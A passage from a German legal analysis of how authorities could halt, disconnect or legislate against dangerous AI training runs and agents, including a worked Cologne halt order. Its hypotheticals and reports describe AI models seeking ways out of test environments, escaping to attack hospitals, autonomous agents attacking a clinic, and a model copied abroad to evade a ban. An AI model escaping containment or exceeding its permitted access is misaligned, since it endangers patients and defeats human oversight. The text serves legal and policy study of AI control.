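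The threshold is a danger, in the individual case, that someone will commit one of seven computer offences, including data espionage, computer fraud and computer sabotage. The BKA must also have the task of averting that danger. Apart from its older duties, such as counter-terrorism, it may act only in three situations:

- The danger is serious, and German authorities can avert it only together with foreign or international bodies.
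- The attack threatens the functioning of federal authorities or institutions.
- The danger or the response could affect Germany's international position or its defence.

The Federal Police may use the powers only for their own tasks, such as protecting borders, railways and air traffic. If the agents in Case C attack a clinic in Munich from servers in Leipzig, and Saxony's police can have the servers switched off, the Federal Police and the BKA might both have no task. The BKA could still give technical help if the Land asked for it.

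The bill does not address a further problem with AI agents. All the listed offences require intent, and in Case C nobody intended the break-ins. The hosting firm could argue that without an offender there is no danger of an offence. Officials would reply that police may avert dangers regardless of guilt, and may also stop a child or a person with a severe mental illness from committing what would otherwise be a crime. That reply is persuasive on guilt but less so on intent, which is part of the offence itself. The problem is smaller once the police have warned the developer, because a company that knowingly lets the attack continue may be accepting the damage, which German criminal law can treat as intent. Until a court has decided the point, it would be prudent for officials to cite the Land's general clause as well, since it requires no offence.

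dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* quotes a junior interior minister, Daniela Ludwig, as arguing that AI makes weak points quicker to find and easier to attack. The government thus had AI in mind as a tool for human attackers.

In Case A, an official might cite section 202c of the Criminal Code, one of the seven offences, but it does not cover a general-purpose model, even one that can hack. The section forbids producing computer programs whose purpose is to commit such crimes. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program's makers must have designed it for that purpose, and that its suitability for crime is not enough.

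Parliament also debated how long a shutdown may last. Steffen Janich of the AfD objected that companies could not be expected to switch off their systems for long periods, as dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse* reported. Daniel Baldy of the Social Democrats answered that the bill did not provide for long-term shutdowns. The text of section 68b contains no time limit, but a developer facing a lasting ban would quote Baldy's answer. The Bundesrat had asked in July whether the burdens on companies were reasonable overall, according to the Bundesregierung, which thought the gain in security justified them.

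### May the Federation take this task from the Länder?

The Basic Law does not mention cyber defence, and averting dangers is mainly a task for the Länder. The government therefore bases the Federation's competence on several grounds. It cites foreign affairs and defence, international terrorism, international crime-fighting, and an unwritten competence for matters that by their nature only the Federation can regulate as grounds for the BKA's powers. It relies mainly on border protection, air traffic and railways for the Federal Police, and on telecommunications and economic matters for the BSI's orders to companies.

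The detectives' association BDK argues that the BKA cannot have its own defensive powers in cyberspace without an amendment to the Basic Law. Its best evidence is the 2006 amendment, which gave the BKA the task of averting international terrorism. That amendment would have been unnecessary if the older competence for police cooperation had been enough. In 2022 the then interior minister, Nancy Faeser, also wanted to amend the Basic Law to strengthen the Federation's role in cybersecurity. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

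*Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes the constitutional framework without judging the bill, and finds much of the question unsettled. Most of the legal opinion it cites rejects a general federal competence for cyberattacks, because the Länder could regulate the subject too. The federal competence for foreign affairs might support some powers for the BKA, but the Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that parliament may not use it to make the foreign intelligence service responsible for internal security in general. The Court has also warned against turning the Federal Police into a general force that competes with the Land police.

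The limits in the bill address part of this criticism. An attack on a federal ministry is plainly a federal matter, and an attack on railway signalling fits the Federal Police's existing role. The BKA's new task based on cooperation with foreign bodies has the weakest justification, because protecting a private company in Stuttgart is still ordinary police work even if officers in the Netherlands have to help.

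The dispute is also practical. The police union GdP (2026) warned in March that it would often be unclear whether the Federal Police, the BKA or a Land's police should handle an attack. Members of the Bundestag objected in a motion that the BSI would receive only 5 percent of nearly 60 million euros a year in planned spending, although the coalition had promised to make it the central agency. The government expects the BKA alone to need 264 additional staff.

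An administrative court cannot ignore the act if it believes the Federation lacked the power to pass it. Under Article 100 of the Basic Law, it must refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, and a ruling could take years. If that court declared section 68b void, an order based only on that section would lose its legal basis. In a domestic attack, the safest course is for the Land authority to issue its own order under the general clause, with the BKA's help.

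### The three cases under police and cybersecurity law

In Case A, the general clause can support a narrow order if officials have evidence about this particular model and a dangerous test in the near future. The order could require disconnecting the machines from the internet, postponing the test or giving independent engineers access. Expert warnings about frontier models in general are not enough, and an order to stop the entire training run would probably fail. The trade ban is too slow, and the cybersecurity powers do not apply until the cluster becomes the source of an attack.

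In Case B, a Land can address an order to the US company but can do little to enforce it. An order to a German reseller is more realistic if the service is contributing to a specific attack, but the AI Act would probably block a general ban on the model. Reuters reports that the new act allows the BKA and the Federal Police to disable servers abroad. They could use this power against an attacker's server, but hardly against the US company's whole service just because the attacker had asked its model for advice.

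International law would also restrict them. The research service thinks measures whose effects stay within cyberspace are probably not a use of force, but notes that German authorities must still respect other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. An earlier paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verfassungsmäßigkeit von sog. „Hackbacks“ im Ausland* (2018), warns that officials often cannot be certain who is behind an attack, so a countermeasure may hit the wrong party and escalate the conflict.

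Case C is the first in which German officials have a solid basis for an order, because an attack in progress is both a concrete and a present danger. Under the general clause, the public order office or the police can order the hosting firm to disconnect the servers at once, and the police can seize them if the firm refuses. Once the new act is in force, the BKA can also prohibit the servers' operation if the agents attack federal authorities or if stopping them requires foreign help. These orders would stop the agents on those servers. Officials would have to show that another escape is likely before they could forbid the developer to run the same model elsewhere in Germany.

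## Drafting a halt order and defending it in court

A worked example shows how narrow a halt order under North Rhine-Westphalia's general clause must be in Case A and where the developer's lawyers will attack it.

Suppose the developer is a German limited company training its model in a data centre in Cologne. On a Tuesday, one of its engineers sends the city's public order office an internal report recording that an earlier version of the model searched for ways out of its test environment. The company plans to let the half-trained model practise hacking tasks on 64 test servers with an internet connection, starting the following Monday.

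### Competence, hearing and facts

The Cologne office has jurisdiction because the test endangers hospitals and waterworks in Cologne. The Bonn office could also claim jurisdiction, since the test endangers those in Bonn just as much, but the servers are in Cologne and officials there can reach them. The Cologne office has no AI specialists. It can ask the BSI to help assess the report, but the city has to issue the order itself.

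The office must let the company comment before issuing the order. Section 28 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, 1976) requires this, and North Rhine-Westphalia's act has almost the same wording. An authority may skip the hearing if delay would be dangerous, but here the office has six days. It can send its questions on Tuesday evening, set a deadline of noon on Thursday and ask the company to promise not to start early. If the company refuses, the office can record the refusal and act at once. A missing hearing was one of the defects in the Biblis order. An authority can normally hold a missed hearing while a lawsuit is pending, but a short order may expire before it does so.

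The order must also state the main facts and legal reasons behind it. The office should explain how the harm would happen: the model receives a hacking task, looks for an easier route than the one its trainers intended, leaves the test servers and breaks into a system that a hospital depends on. The similar escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support the forecast, but the office still needs evidence about this model.

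The company might reply on Thursday that it has fixed the fault, while the BSI's experts find that the fix closes only one of the two escape routes in the internal report. The order should then include both the reply and the assessment, because a court will want to know why the office did not believe the company. The office should also distinguish the engineers' observation that the earlier version searched for a way out from its own inference that the present version may find one. On these facts, the office can argue that there is a concrete danger.

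### What the order demands

On Friday morning the office delivers an order with these terms:

1. For fourteen days, the company may not run hacking tasks with the model now in training, or with any saved version or copy of it, on a machine that can reach the internet.
2. By 6 p.m. on Saturday, the company must physically disconnect the 64 servers in test room 4 from all outside networks.
3. The company must keep its logs of the earlier escape attempts and let an engineer whom the office names read them.
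4. Items 1 and 2 end early if an independent engineer confirms in writing that the test environment has no usable route to outside systems.
5. The office orders immediate enforcement of items 1 to 3.
6. For each breach of item 1, the company must expect a penalty of 100,000 euros. If it misses the deadline in item 2, a contractor will disconnect the servers at its expense, at an estimated cost of 3,000 euros.

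The main training run can continue on the other machines.

An order must be precise enough for the recipient to know what to do, so a technician who reads item 2 should know which cables to pull. In *Energieverbrauchskennzeichnung* (2023), a case about energy labels, Munich's administrative court (VG München) held a market surveillance order unlawful because it merely repeated the statute. The legal basis allowed only necessary measures relating to particular products. An order "not to endanger public safety through AI" would have much the same defect. An order can also be too specific. If item 1 named only one version of the model, the company could save a new version on Sunday and test that one.

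The office should record which milder measures it considered. Closer monitoring would burden the company less, but an agent can leave a server in seconds, and the person watching the logs may not notice until minutes later. A promise by the company to be careful would not close the second escape route. Running the test on an isolated copy of the internet might work equally well, and item 1 already allows it.

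### Immediate enforcement and the penalty

An objection or an action for annulment normally suspends an order under section 80(1) of the Administrative Courts Code (Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung) (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2026). The suspension can continue even after the company loses in the first court, until three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal. Without item 5, the company could sue and run the test before the court ruled, even if the order was lawful.

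Section 80(2) allows the authority to order immediate enforcement in the public interest. The authority must then explain in writing why enforcement cannot wait, as well as why the halt order is justified. In *Beschluss v. 31.10.2025* (2025), Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) accepted an authority's reasons because they were not formulaic and showed that it had weighed the conflicting interests in the individual case. The court linked this duty to Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees effective legal protection against the state. The Cologne office could write that the test begins on Monday, that no court can decide the main case by then, and that an injury to a patient could not be undone, whereas the company would lose at most fourteen days of one kind of training.

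The authority does not have to give these separate reasons if delay would be dangerous and it takes a precautionary measure that it expressly calls an emergency measure (Notstandsmaßnahme). Such a measure still needs a statutory basis. Police officers do not need to use the label, because challenges to their orders that cannot wait have no suspensive effect. If the company started the test on Sunday night, they could order the disconnection on the spot.

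The Land's enforcement act limits each penalty payment to 100,000 euros. The office can impose a new one for each further breach, but a frontier developer might simply pay. Item 2 is more effective because a contractor can carry it out without the company's cooperation, with police help if necessary. Item 6 gives the written warning that the office must normally issue before taking these steps.

### The application for interim relief

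The company can go straight to the administrative court. In a teaching case from Mohr Siebeck (2026), a public order authority in North Rhine-Westphalia issues a similar order, giving someone three days to clear a hall. The case explains that the Land's law does not provide for a prior objection to that order. The company has a month to sue, but it can apply for interim relief before suing. In urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone.

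The application should ask the court to restore the suspensive effect that the office removed from items 1 to 3. It should also ask the court to order suspensive effect for item 6, where there is none yet because a statute in North Rhine-Westphalia removes it from challenges to enforcement measures. The applicant in VG München's *Beschluss v. 06.03.2025* (2025) made the same two requests. The court refused both because the state's interest in enforcement outweighed the applicant's interest in delaying it.

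According to a student outline from HU Berlin, the court first asks whether the main lawsuit is likely to succeed and then weighs the interests. If a statute removed the suspensive effect, the company's interest must outweigh the state's for the company to win. If the authority removed it, the state's interest must outweigh the company's, so the company wins if the two weigh equally. This difference could decide the case, because a court can hardly establish over a weekend how likely a model is to escape.

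Urgency can change while the court considers the application. Alpmann Schmidt's *Entscheidung des Monats* (2024), a study guide's report of a ruling, explains that the special interest in enforcement must exist when the court decides, and that the authority can correct mistakes about urgency during the proceedings. If the company announced on Saturday that it was postponing the test by a month, the office would have trouble defending item 5 on Sunday.

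Under section 80(5), the court can restore the suspensive effect in part, for a limited time or on conditions. For example, it might leave the servers disconnected but restrict the named engineer's access to the logs to protect the trade secrets in them.

Either side can appeal to the Land's higher administrative court in Münster. If the company loses there too, it can lodge a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court, which granted 39 of the 4,595 it decided in 2024. By the time the case got that far, the order would probably have expired, and the company would have to ask for a declaration that the order had been unlawful, as RWE did over Biblis.

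### The gap in KI-MIG

As published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, section 11(7) of KI-MIG, the German act that implements the EU AI Act, removes suspensive effect for only two groups of orders. The first is decisions by the financial regulator BaFin, including its penalties. The second is decisions by product authorities about AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain provisions on radio equipment and medical devices.

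A bank must therefore switch off its credit-scoring system while it challenges BaFin's order, but the maker of a manipulative companion chatbot can normally keep the chatbot online while challenging an order from the Federal Network Agency. Because the Agency is not a ministry, the maker would normally also have to file an objection with it before going to court, which lengthens the delay.

No other statute seems to close this gap. The best candidate is section 217 of the Telecommunications Act, under which objections and lawsuits against decisions of the Federal Network Agency have no suspensive effect. Its wording does not expressly limit which decisions it covers, but as part of a telecommunications act it most naturally covers only decisions under that act. KI-MIG supports this reading because it has a special rule for AI in radio equipment, which the Agency also supervises. Parliament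 would hardly have needed that rule if every decision of the Agency were already enforceable at once.

The Agency can still order immediate enforcement case by case under section 80(2), and EU law may sometimes require it to. In 1990 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its authorities had let wine producers' objections delay compulsory distillation orders under EU rules. Because of the gap, the Agency must write separate reasons for immediate enforcement and, unlike BaFin, would lose in court if the competing interests were evenly balanced. Parliament could fix this by adding one sentence to section 11(7).

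### Freedom of occupation and property

To judge the company's prospects in the case, the Cologne court must examine the company's basic rights, starting with the freedom of occupation in Article 12. In a 1958 case about a pharmacist who wanted to open a new shop, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished rules on how people practise an occupation from rules on whether they may take it up. Reasonable public interests can justify rules on practice. The state may impose entry conditions that an applicant cannot influence only to avert a grave danger to an especially important public interest.

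The Cologne order is a two-week restriction on how the company tests a model, so the lighter standard applies, and preventing attacks on hospitals easily meets it. A permanent ban on training frontier models would come much closer to barring people from an occupation. Officials would then need stronger evidence and a more specific statute.

Article 14 protects the company's ownership of its servers, but not its hope of releasing a model before competitors do. The order limits how the company may use its property but does not expropriate it. In its 2016 judgment on the nuclear phase-out, the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that expropriation requires the state to take property in order to acquire it. The phase-out statute had only ended the property's use. The company therefore cannot demand compensation under Article 14(3).

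### Is a training run research?

The company will prefer to rely on the freedom of research in Article 5(3), which has no express statutory limit and can be restricted only to protect other constitutional values. An official could invoke the protection of patients' lives, but not a mere policy goal such as giving German competitors time to catch up.

In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court defined scientific activity as a serious and systematic attempt to discover the truth. The definition does not exclude companies, and lawyers generally accept that industrial research can qualify. Parts of frontier AI development fit the definition well, as when engineers change one feature of a training method, predict the effect and measure whether they were right.

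The argument is weaker for a long run that follows a tested recipe to make a product. The developer does not know exactly what the finished model will be able to do, but a drug company does not know exactly how a new factory will perform either, and nobody would count ordinary production as research for that reason. Secrecy also counts against the developer, because some lawyers regard openness to criticism as part of science. It is not decisive, since a laboratory may have good reasons to publish late.

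A court would probably look at each activity separately. The narrow Cologne order would then be easier to defend than a halt to the main run in every respect but one. It is harder to defend because the hacking test looks more like an experiment than anything else the company does. But the company has to use other people's networks for the risky version of the test, and research freedom does not include a right to experiment on a hospital that has not agreed.

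The Federal Constitutional Court's 2010 judgment on genetic engineering upheld restrictions on releasing genetically modified organisms, including for research, to protect interests such as health, property and the environment. This also supports the city's argument about the weight of these interests. The Court let parliament act before science had settled the risks, but a public order office does not have the same freedom to do so, and the judgment does not reduce the evidence the city needs.

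### Which companies can invoke these rights

Whether a company counts as a "domestic legal person" under Article 19(3) depends on its actual seat, not its shareholders' nationality. If a US group trained its model through a German subsidiary with its own management in Cologne, the subsidiary could invoke Articles 5, 12 and 14.

Companies from other EU states can do the same. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed an Italian furniture manufacturer to invoke the right to property, reasoning that EU law forbids Germany from treating such companies worse than German ones when their business falls within its scope.

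A US company that operates in Germany only through a branch is in a weaker position. In 2017 Munich prosecutors searched the local office of Jones Day, a US law firm that was investigating the diesel scandal for Volkswagen. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the firm's complaint in 2018 because its seat was outside the EU and its German offices were not independent enough to count as domestic organisations. Non-EU companies can still invoke procedural guarantees such as the right to a hearing in court.

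A US company can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which has the rank of a federal statute in Germany and protects the possessions of every legal person. It can invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, when authorities apply the EU AI Act. The Rosneft judgment also allowed a company from Moscow to challenge unlawful interference with its legal rights. An official should therefore draft the order with the same care whoever receives it.

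### The duty to protect life

The city will answer with Article 2(2), the right to life. Since its 1975 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that this right also obliges the state to protect people from harm by private parties. That duty applies to harm by a developer whose agents could disable a hospital.

The state can normally choose how to fulfil this duty. In October 1977, after the Red Army Faction had kidnapped the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer, his son asked the Court to make the government exchange prisoners for him. The Court confirmed that the state had to protect Schleyer's life but refused to prescribe how, even though he was in imminent danger of death. The kidnappers murdered him two days later.

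For the same reason, the duty gives an official no power to issue a halt order. It requires the state as a whole to act effectively, and parliament fulfils it mainly by passing statutes. The duty doesn't specify which authority may act, against whom or how far. Under the reservation of statute, parliament must settle those points. If the duty were itself a power, officials could restrict anyone's freedom whenever somebody else's health was at risk, and police acts would be largely unnecessary.

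Once a statute gives officials a power, the duty affects how they use it. It strengthens the patients' side when the court tests whether the Cologne order is proportionate. It can also require the office to use a power that would otherwise be discretionary. If lives were in acute danger and only a disconnection could save them, a hospital could ask the administrative court to compel the office to act.

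The city would probably win the interim proceedings on the ban and the disconnection, because the evidence concerns this model, the test is three days away, the restriction is short and the company can continue most of its work. The company's claim that the AI Act blocks police law is weak while the model is unreleased. The city would probably lose if the office had halted the whole run for three months on the same evidence, since the internal report contains no evidence that ordinary training endangers a hospital.

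### Compensation for the halt

A company that caused the danger normally bears its own losses from a lawful order. The 2016 nuclear judgment qualifies this rule for statutes that permanently end a lawful business. The Court held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, but it still required parliament to provide compensation or another adjustment for some electricity that the operators could no longer produce and some investments that had become worthless. A statute banning a type of model that developers had lawfully built might raise the same problem, but a fourteen-day order against a dangerous test does not.

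The order can remain lawful even if the internal report turns out to be wrong and the model could never have escaped, because courts judge whether there was a danger by what a careful official could know at the time. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice held, under North Rhine-Westphalia's act, that a person subject to such an order can claim compensation like an uninvolved person, provided they were not responsible for the misleading appearance of danger. A developer whose own engineers wrote the alarming report would struggle to meet that condition.

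If the order is unlawful, the city owes compensation even if it was not at fault. This compensation covers ordinary lost earnings or the usual value of using the property. Section 40 of the public order act allows compensation for further lost profit only where refusing it would be unfairly harsh. If the 64 servers would rent for 20,000 euros a day, a fourteen-day halt would cost the city 280,000 euros. An unlawful three-month halt of a cluster whose use is worth a million euros a day would cost about 90 million euros.

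If officials were also negligent, the company can claim full damages, including lost profit, under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law. It loses this claim if it carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the damage, which is why the nuclear operators that had not challenged their orders did badly in court. Civil courts decide both kinds of claim. Many federal agencies have no equivalent of the Land's rule on liability without fault, so the company would also rely on judge-made compensation for unlawful interference with property.

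### A company with no German seat

If the developer were a Californian company that rented the same 64 servers and controlled the test remotely, the office could still carry out the order because the hardware is in Cologne. It could address the order to both the developer and the data-centre operator, and a contractor could disconnect the servers even if the developer never replied.

In Case B the servers are abroad, and the first difficulty is delivering the order. A German authority may post official documents to another country only if international law allows it. The United States has not joined the 1977 European convention on serving administrative documents, so the office may have to use diplomatic or consular channels, which can take months. If the company sues in Germany, the court can require it to name someone to receive documents, but that does not help deliver the original order.

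German officials cannot enforce a halt order on US soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the 1927 Lotus case that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. US courts also generally refuse to collect penalties that foreign authorities impose under their public law.

Assets in Germany give officials some leverage. They could collect an unpaid penalty from money that German customers owe the company, or seize its shares in a German subsidiary. They could not take money from the subsidiary's own bank account, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person that does not owe the penalty. Even so, a penalty of 100,000 euros per breach may be less than the company earns in Germany in a day.

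The Commission can do more under the AI Act. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact, before offering a general-purpose model there. The Commission can also have its unpaid fines enforced against the provider's assets in any member state. Germany would still have to ask the US authorities to stop the servers, and they would need a basis in US law to do so.

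## How fast parliament could create the missing power

Existing law leaves its widest gap in Case A, where a city can postpone one dangerous test but no German authority can order a company to stop training a frontier model altogether. Parliament could create that power, but ordinary statutes take months. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the act implementing the EU AI Act for 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the implementing act has applied only since 29 July. In a crisis, the Bundestag has sometimes needed less than a week.

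### The contact-ban law of 1977

The kidnappers of Hanns Martin Schleyer wanted to force the release of imprisoned Red Army Faction members. Officials suspected that the prisoners were helping to direct the kidnapping through their lawyers, so they wanted to cut off all contact. No statute allowed them to keep prisoners from their defence lawyers in this way. They did it anyway, and parliament legislated afterwards:

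- 5 September: The kidnappers seize Schleyer in Cologne and kill his driver and three police officers. Within days the authorities isolate the prisoners, relying on the criminal-law defence of necessity.
- 23 September: The Federal Court of Justice accepts that justification.
- 28 September: The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats jointly introduce a bill, and the Bundestag holds the first reading.
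- 29 September: The Bundestag holds the second and third readings and passes the bill.
- 30 September: The Bundesrat consents.
- 2 October: The act enters into force, and the federal justice minister, Hans-Jochen Vogel, orders the isolation again under the new provisions.
- 4 October: The Federal Constitutional Court refuses to suspend the act.
- 20 October: The minister lifts the isolation. The Bundestag commemorates Schleyer, whom the kidnappers have murdered, as the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/50* (1977) records.

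Parliament took four days to turn the bill into a statute in force. Before that, the government had relied on necessity for more than three weeks.

The bill moved so fast because the opposition had helped to introduce it. A government bill must first go to the Bundesrat, which normally has six weeks to comment, but a bill from members of the Bundestag skips this step. According to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/44* (1977), 371 members voted for the bill, 4 voted against and 17 abstained. All four opponents and twelve of the abstainers were Social Democrats, members of the chancellor's party. Their group leader, Herbert Wehner, told the chamber that the group had argued about the bill from Tuesday afternoon until late evening, and again on the day of the vote.

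The Bundestag wrote the *Kontaktsperregesetz* in a hurry, but the law sets strict conditions for isolating prisoners. There must be a present danger to someone's life, limb or liberty, and specific facts must suggest that it comes from a terrorist group. A Land government decides, or the federal justice minister if several Länder have to act. The deciding authority may isolate only prisoners with a defined link to terrorist offences, and no more of them than the danger requires. Its decision lapses unless a senior court confirms it within two weeks, and ends after 30 days at the latest, though the authority can make a new one.

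The act left isolated prisoners with no lawyer they could talk to, and parliament took eight years to correct this fault. In 1985 it let them have a court-appointed lawyer as a contact. The Federal Constitutional Court had upheld the original version on 1 August 1978. According to an official review that the Bundestag later printed, there was no known harm to criminal trials, and the defence lawyers who complained to the Court had not shown in enough detail how the ban had hindered them.

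### Necessity as a basis for state action

In September 1977 the authorities relied on the defence in section 34 of the Criminal Code. A person who commits an offence does not act unlawfully if there is no other way to avert a present danger, the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm, and the act is an appropriate means. For example, a passer-by may smash a car window to rescue a child from the heat.

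The Federal Court of Justice treated section 34 as expressing a general principle that the state could use too. The argument has some force, because it seems strange that officials should have to let a hostage die because no statute authorises them to act, when a private citizen could act to save him.

Most scholars of public law reject this reasoning. Section 34 determines whether someone has committed a crime. It does not specify which authority may act, after what procedure or for how long, all of which the essential-matters doctrine reserves for parliament. Treating it as a source of power would also let officials ignore the conditions in police law whenever those were inconvenient, because human life outweighs almost any competing interest. Böckenförde, whose 1978 proposal for a constitutional amendment responded partly to these events, objected that necessity would become an open-ended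 general power. A later paper among the Bundestag's printed documents describes section 34 as a limitless reserve for the executive and "eine Art zweites Gesetzgebungsverfahren" (a kind of second legislative procedure). It also says that parliament legalised unlawful state action after the event. Formally, the contact-ban act applied only from October and did not validate the earlier orders, but it spared the government from having to defend its reliance on necessity for much longer.

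Another case from the same period shows that the defence can be used to excuse serious harm to an innocent person. Around New Year 1976, the domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the nuclear industry, and planted a listening device because it suspected him of helping terrorists. The government later cited necessity, but Traube was innocent and had already lost his job. Nobody outside the executive had checked the suspicion, whereas an ordinary surveillance statute would have required some form of independent oversight.

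Officials cannot rely on necessity to protect them personally either. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, a deputy police chief in Frankfurt, had a kidnapper threatened with pain to make him reveal where a boy was. In 2004 a court rejected Daschner's necessity defence and found him guilty, though it gave him only a warning with a suspended fine.

Private persons can still rely on the necessity defence. In Case C, a technician at the hosting firm who disconnects the attacking servers without waiting for the police could invoke it if the customer complained. An official who wants to order the firm to disconnect them needs a separate legal power, because a halt order has to bind the company and a defence against punishment cannot do that.

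### The Infection Protection Act in March 2020

In the pandemic the Länder started with a real statute, so the government never had to fall back on necessity. Parliament then added the federal powers described earlier almost as quickly as it had acted in 1977:

- 21 and 22 March: The health ministry's draft circulates over the weekend. After criticism, the minister drops a plan to trace contacts with mobile phone data.
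- 23 March: The cabinet approves the draft.
- 24 March: The coalition groups introduce it in the Bundestag as their own bill.
- 25 March: The Bundestag holds all three readings in one day, passes the bill and declares the epidemic situation.
- 27 March: The Bundesrat consents, the Federal President signs the act and the law gazette publishes it.
- 28 March: The main provisions enter into force.

Infection threatened parliament too. The Venice Commission records that on 25 March the Bundestag lowered its quorum from half its members to a quarter. Committees could also vote electronically.

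A Land can legislate just as fast. Bavaria's parliament passed its own infection protection act on the same day. North Rhine-Westphalia's government wanted similar speed for a bill that would have let it compel doctors and nurses to work, but the opposition insisted on a hearing. The delay of about two weeks did little harm, and by the time the Landtag passed the bill on 14 April, a voluntary register had replaced compulsory service, the most doubtful provision. The Land route is relevant to an official in Cologne because a Land parliament could add a power over dangerous AI tests to its police law without involving the Bundesrat.

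Under its rules of procedure, the Bundestag can hold several readings in a day or two only if two thirds of the members present agree to shorten certain intervals between the stages. With every member present, the coalition and the Greens would narrowly miss that majority, as they would in a vote on a state of tension. A refusal would delay the bill by only a few days, because the act itself needs only an ordinary majority.

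A law passed in a week would come soon enough to stop a training run that lasts months, but too late to stop agents that can copy themselves in minutes. The developer would also have a week's notice. The prisoners of 1977 could not leave while the Bundestag debated, but the developer in Case A could copy its half-trained model to a data centre abroad before the second reading. Officials would therefore need a short-term order under police law, like the one in Cologne, until the law passed.

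### Legislating without the Bundestag: Article 81

If the Bundestag refused to pass a halt statute, the government might look to Article 81 of the Basic Law, the legislative emergency (Gesetzgebungsnotstand). It allows a bill to become law against the Bundestag's will, but only after a political breakdown:

1. The chancellor asks for a vote of confidence and loses, and the Federal President does not dissolve the Bundestag.
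2. The Bundestag rejects a bill that the government has declared urgent, or one that the chancellor had linked to the confidence vote.
3. At the government's request and with the Bundesrat's consent, the president declares a legislative emergency for that bill.
4. The government introduces the bill again. If the Bundestag rejects it, adopts a version the government has called unacceptable or fails to pass it within four weeks, the bill becomes law to the extent that the Bundesrat consents.

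For six months after the first declaration, the government can use the same route for other bills that the Bundestag rejects. After that, it cannot use the route again during the same chancellor's term. Statutes already passed this way stay in force, but they may not amend the Basic Law or suspend any part of it.

The drafters of Article 81 were thinking of Weimar's last years, when parties that could not govern together still combined to block the government. The article lets a minority chancellor keep the state running in that situation, with the Bundesrat as a check. No government has used it. When chancellors lost confidence votes in 1972, 1982, 2005 and 2024, the president dissolved the Bundestag each time.

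The Article 81 procedure is very slow for dealing with a sudden danger. A chancellor with a majority can pass a statute to halt an AI developer in a week, and so has no reason to lose the confidence vote that Article 81 requires. If the government has already collapsed and the chancellor has no majority, the procedure could take a further month or more. Article 81 would matter for AI only if the danger lasted, the Bundestag was deadlocked over it and the Länder backed the government.

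### Kalkar and the decision on uncertain risks

A week after upholding the contact-ban act, the same Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court decided how parliament must deal with a technology whose dangers nobody fully understands. This 1978 nuclear decision, which shaped the essential-matters doctrine, concerned a fast breeder at Kalkar on the Lower Rhine, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. A farmer who lived nearby had challenged the construction permit. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster doubted that the general wording of the Atomic Energy Act was enough to authorise a type of reactor with such far-reaching consequences, so it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

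The Court upheld the act on 8 August 1978. It held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear energy and had done so, and that breeder reactors did not need a separate statute at that stage. Parliament could also tie permits to the "state of science and technology" instead of fixing technical limits itself, because safety requirements would then rise as knowledge grew.

The judges did not require parliament to exclude every conceivable harm, because it could then hardly permit any technology. Precautions must make damage practically impossible by the standard of practical reason, and the public has to bear the remaining uncertainty, which lawyers call residual risk (Restrisiko). Where experts disagree about a technology, parliament and the government bear the political responsibility, and courts should not replace their assessment with their own.

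Despite that freedom, the Basic Law may require parliament to review whether its decision can stand if new developments that it could not foresee decisively undermine the basis of that decision. The breeder never went into operation. Its builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the Land withheld the final permit and the Federation abandoned the project in 1991.

Under Kalkar, parliament would have a wide choice in how to regulate AI. It could permit frontier training under safety conditions, require a licence above some level of computing power, or forbid a type of experiment before scientists agree on the risk. It would have to make the basic choice itself, but the statute could refer to the state of science for the tests a developer must run. Parliament would also have to revisit the law. A threshold based on 2026 models could be out of date within a year, so a fixed review date would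 be sensible.

Kalkar does not show that parliament must legislate on AI now. The state shared responsibility for the reactor's dangers because it had licensed the reactor, whereas German law requires no licence to train a model. The state's duty to protect life still applies, but the Court normally finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or has taken plainly inadequate measures.

### What a fast AI statute would need

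The contact-ban act is a better template for a halt power than the first version of section 5 of the Infection Protection Act, which left the emergency undefined. A comparable AI provision could require specific facts showing that a model in training is likely to cause grave harm, name the authority that decides, list the orders it may issue, and make them lapse after two weeks unless a court confirms them. A 30-day limit with the option of a new order would suit a training run, since experts could examine the model in that time. The provision should also expressly cover copies and successor models, because a developer can save its model under another name.

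Parliament could not pass a statute ordering one named company to stop, because Article 19(1) forbids statutes that restrict a basic right only in a single case. The 1977 act was prompted by one kidnapping, but it complied because its wording covers any future case of the same kind.

EU law could cause more delay than the Bundestag. The AI Act arguably covers the subject already, and a 2015 directive requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products and online services, then normally wait three months before adopting them. A power to halt training might not count as such a rule, but a power to ban a service probably would. The government would have to use the directive's urgent procedure for serious and unforeseeable threats to public health or safety, because a court can refuse to apply rules that a state failed to notify.

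### Should Germany amend the Basic Law?

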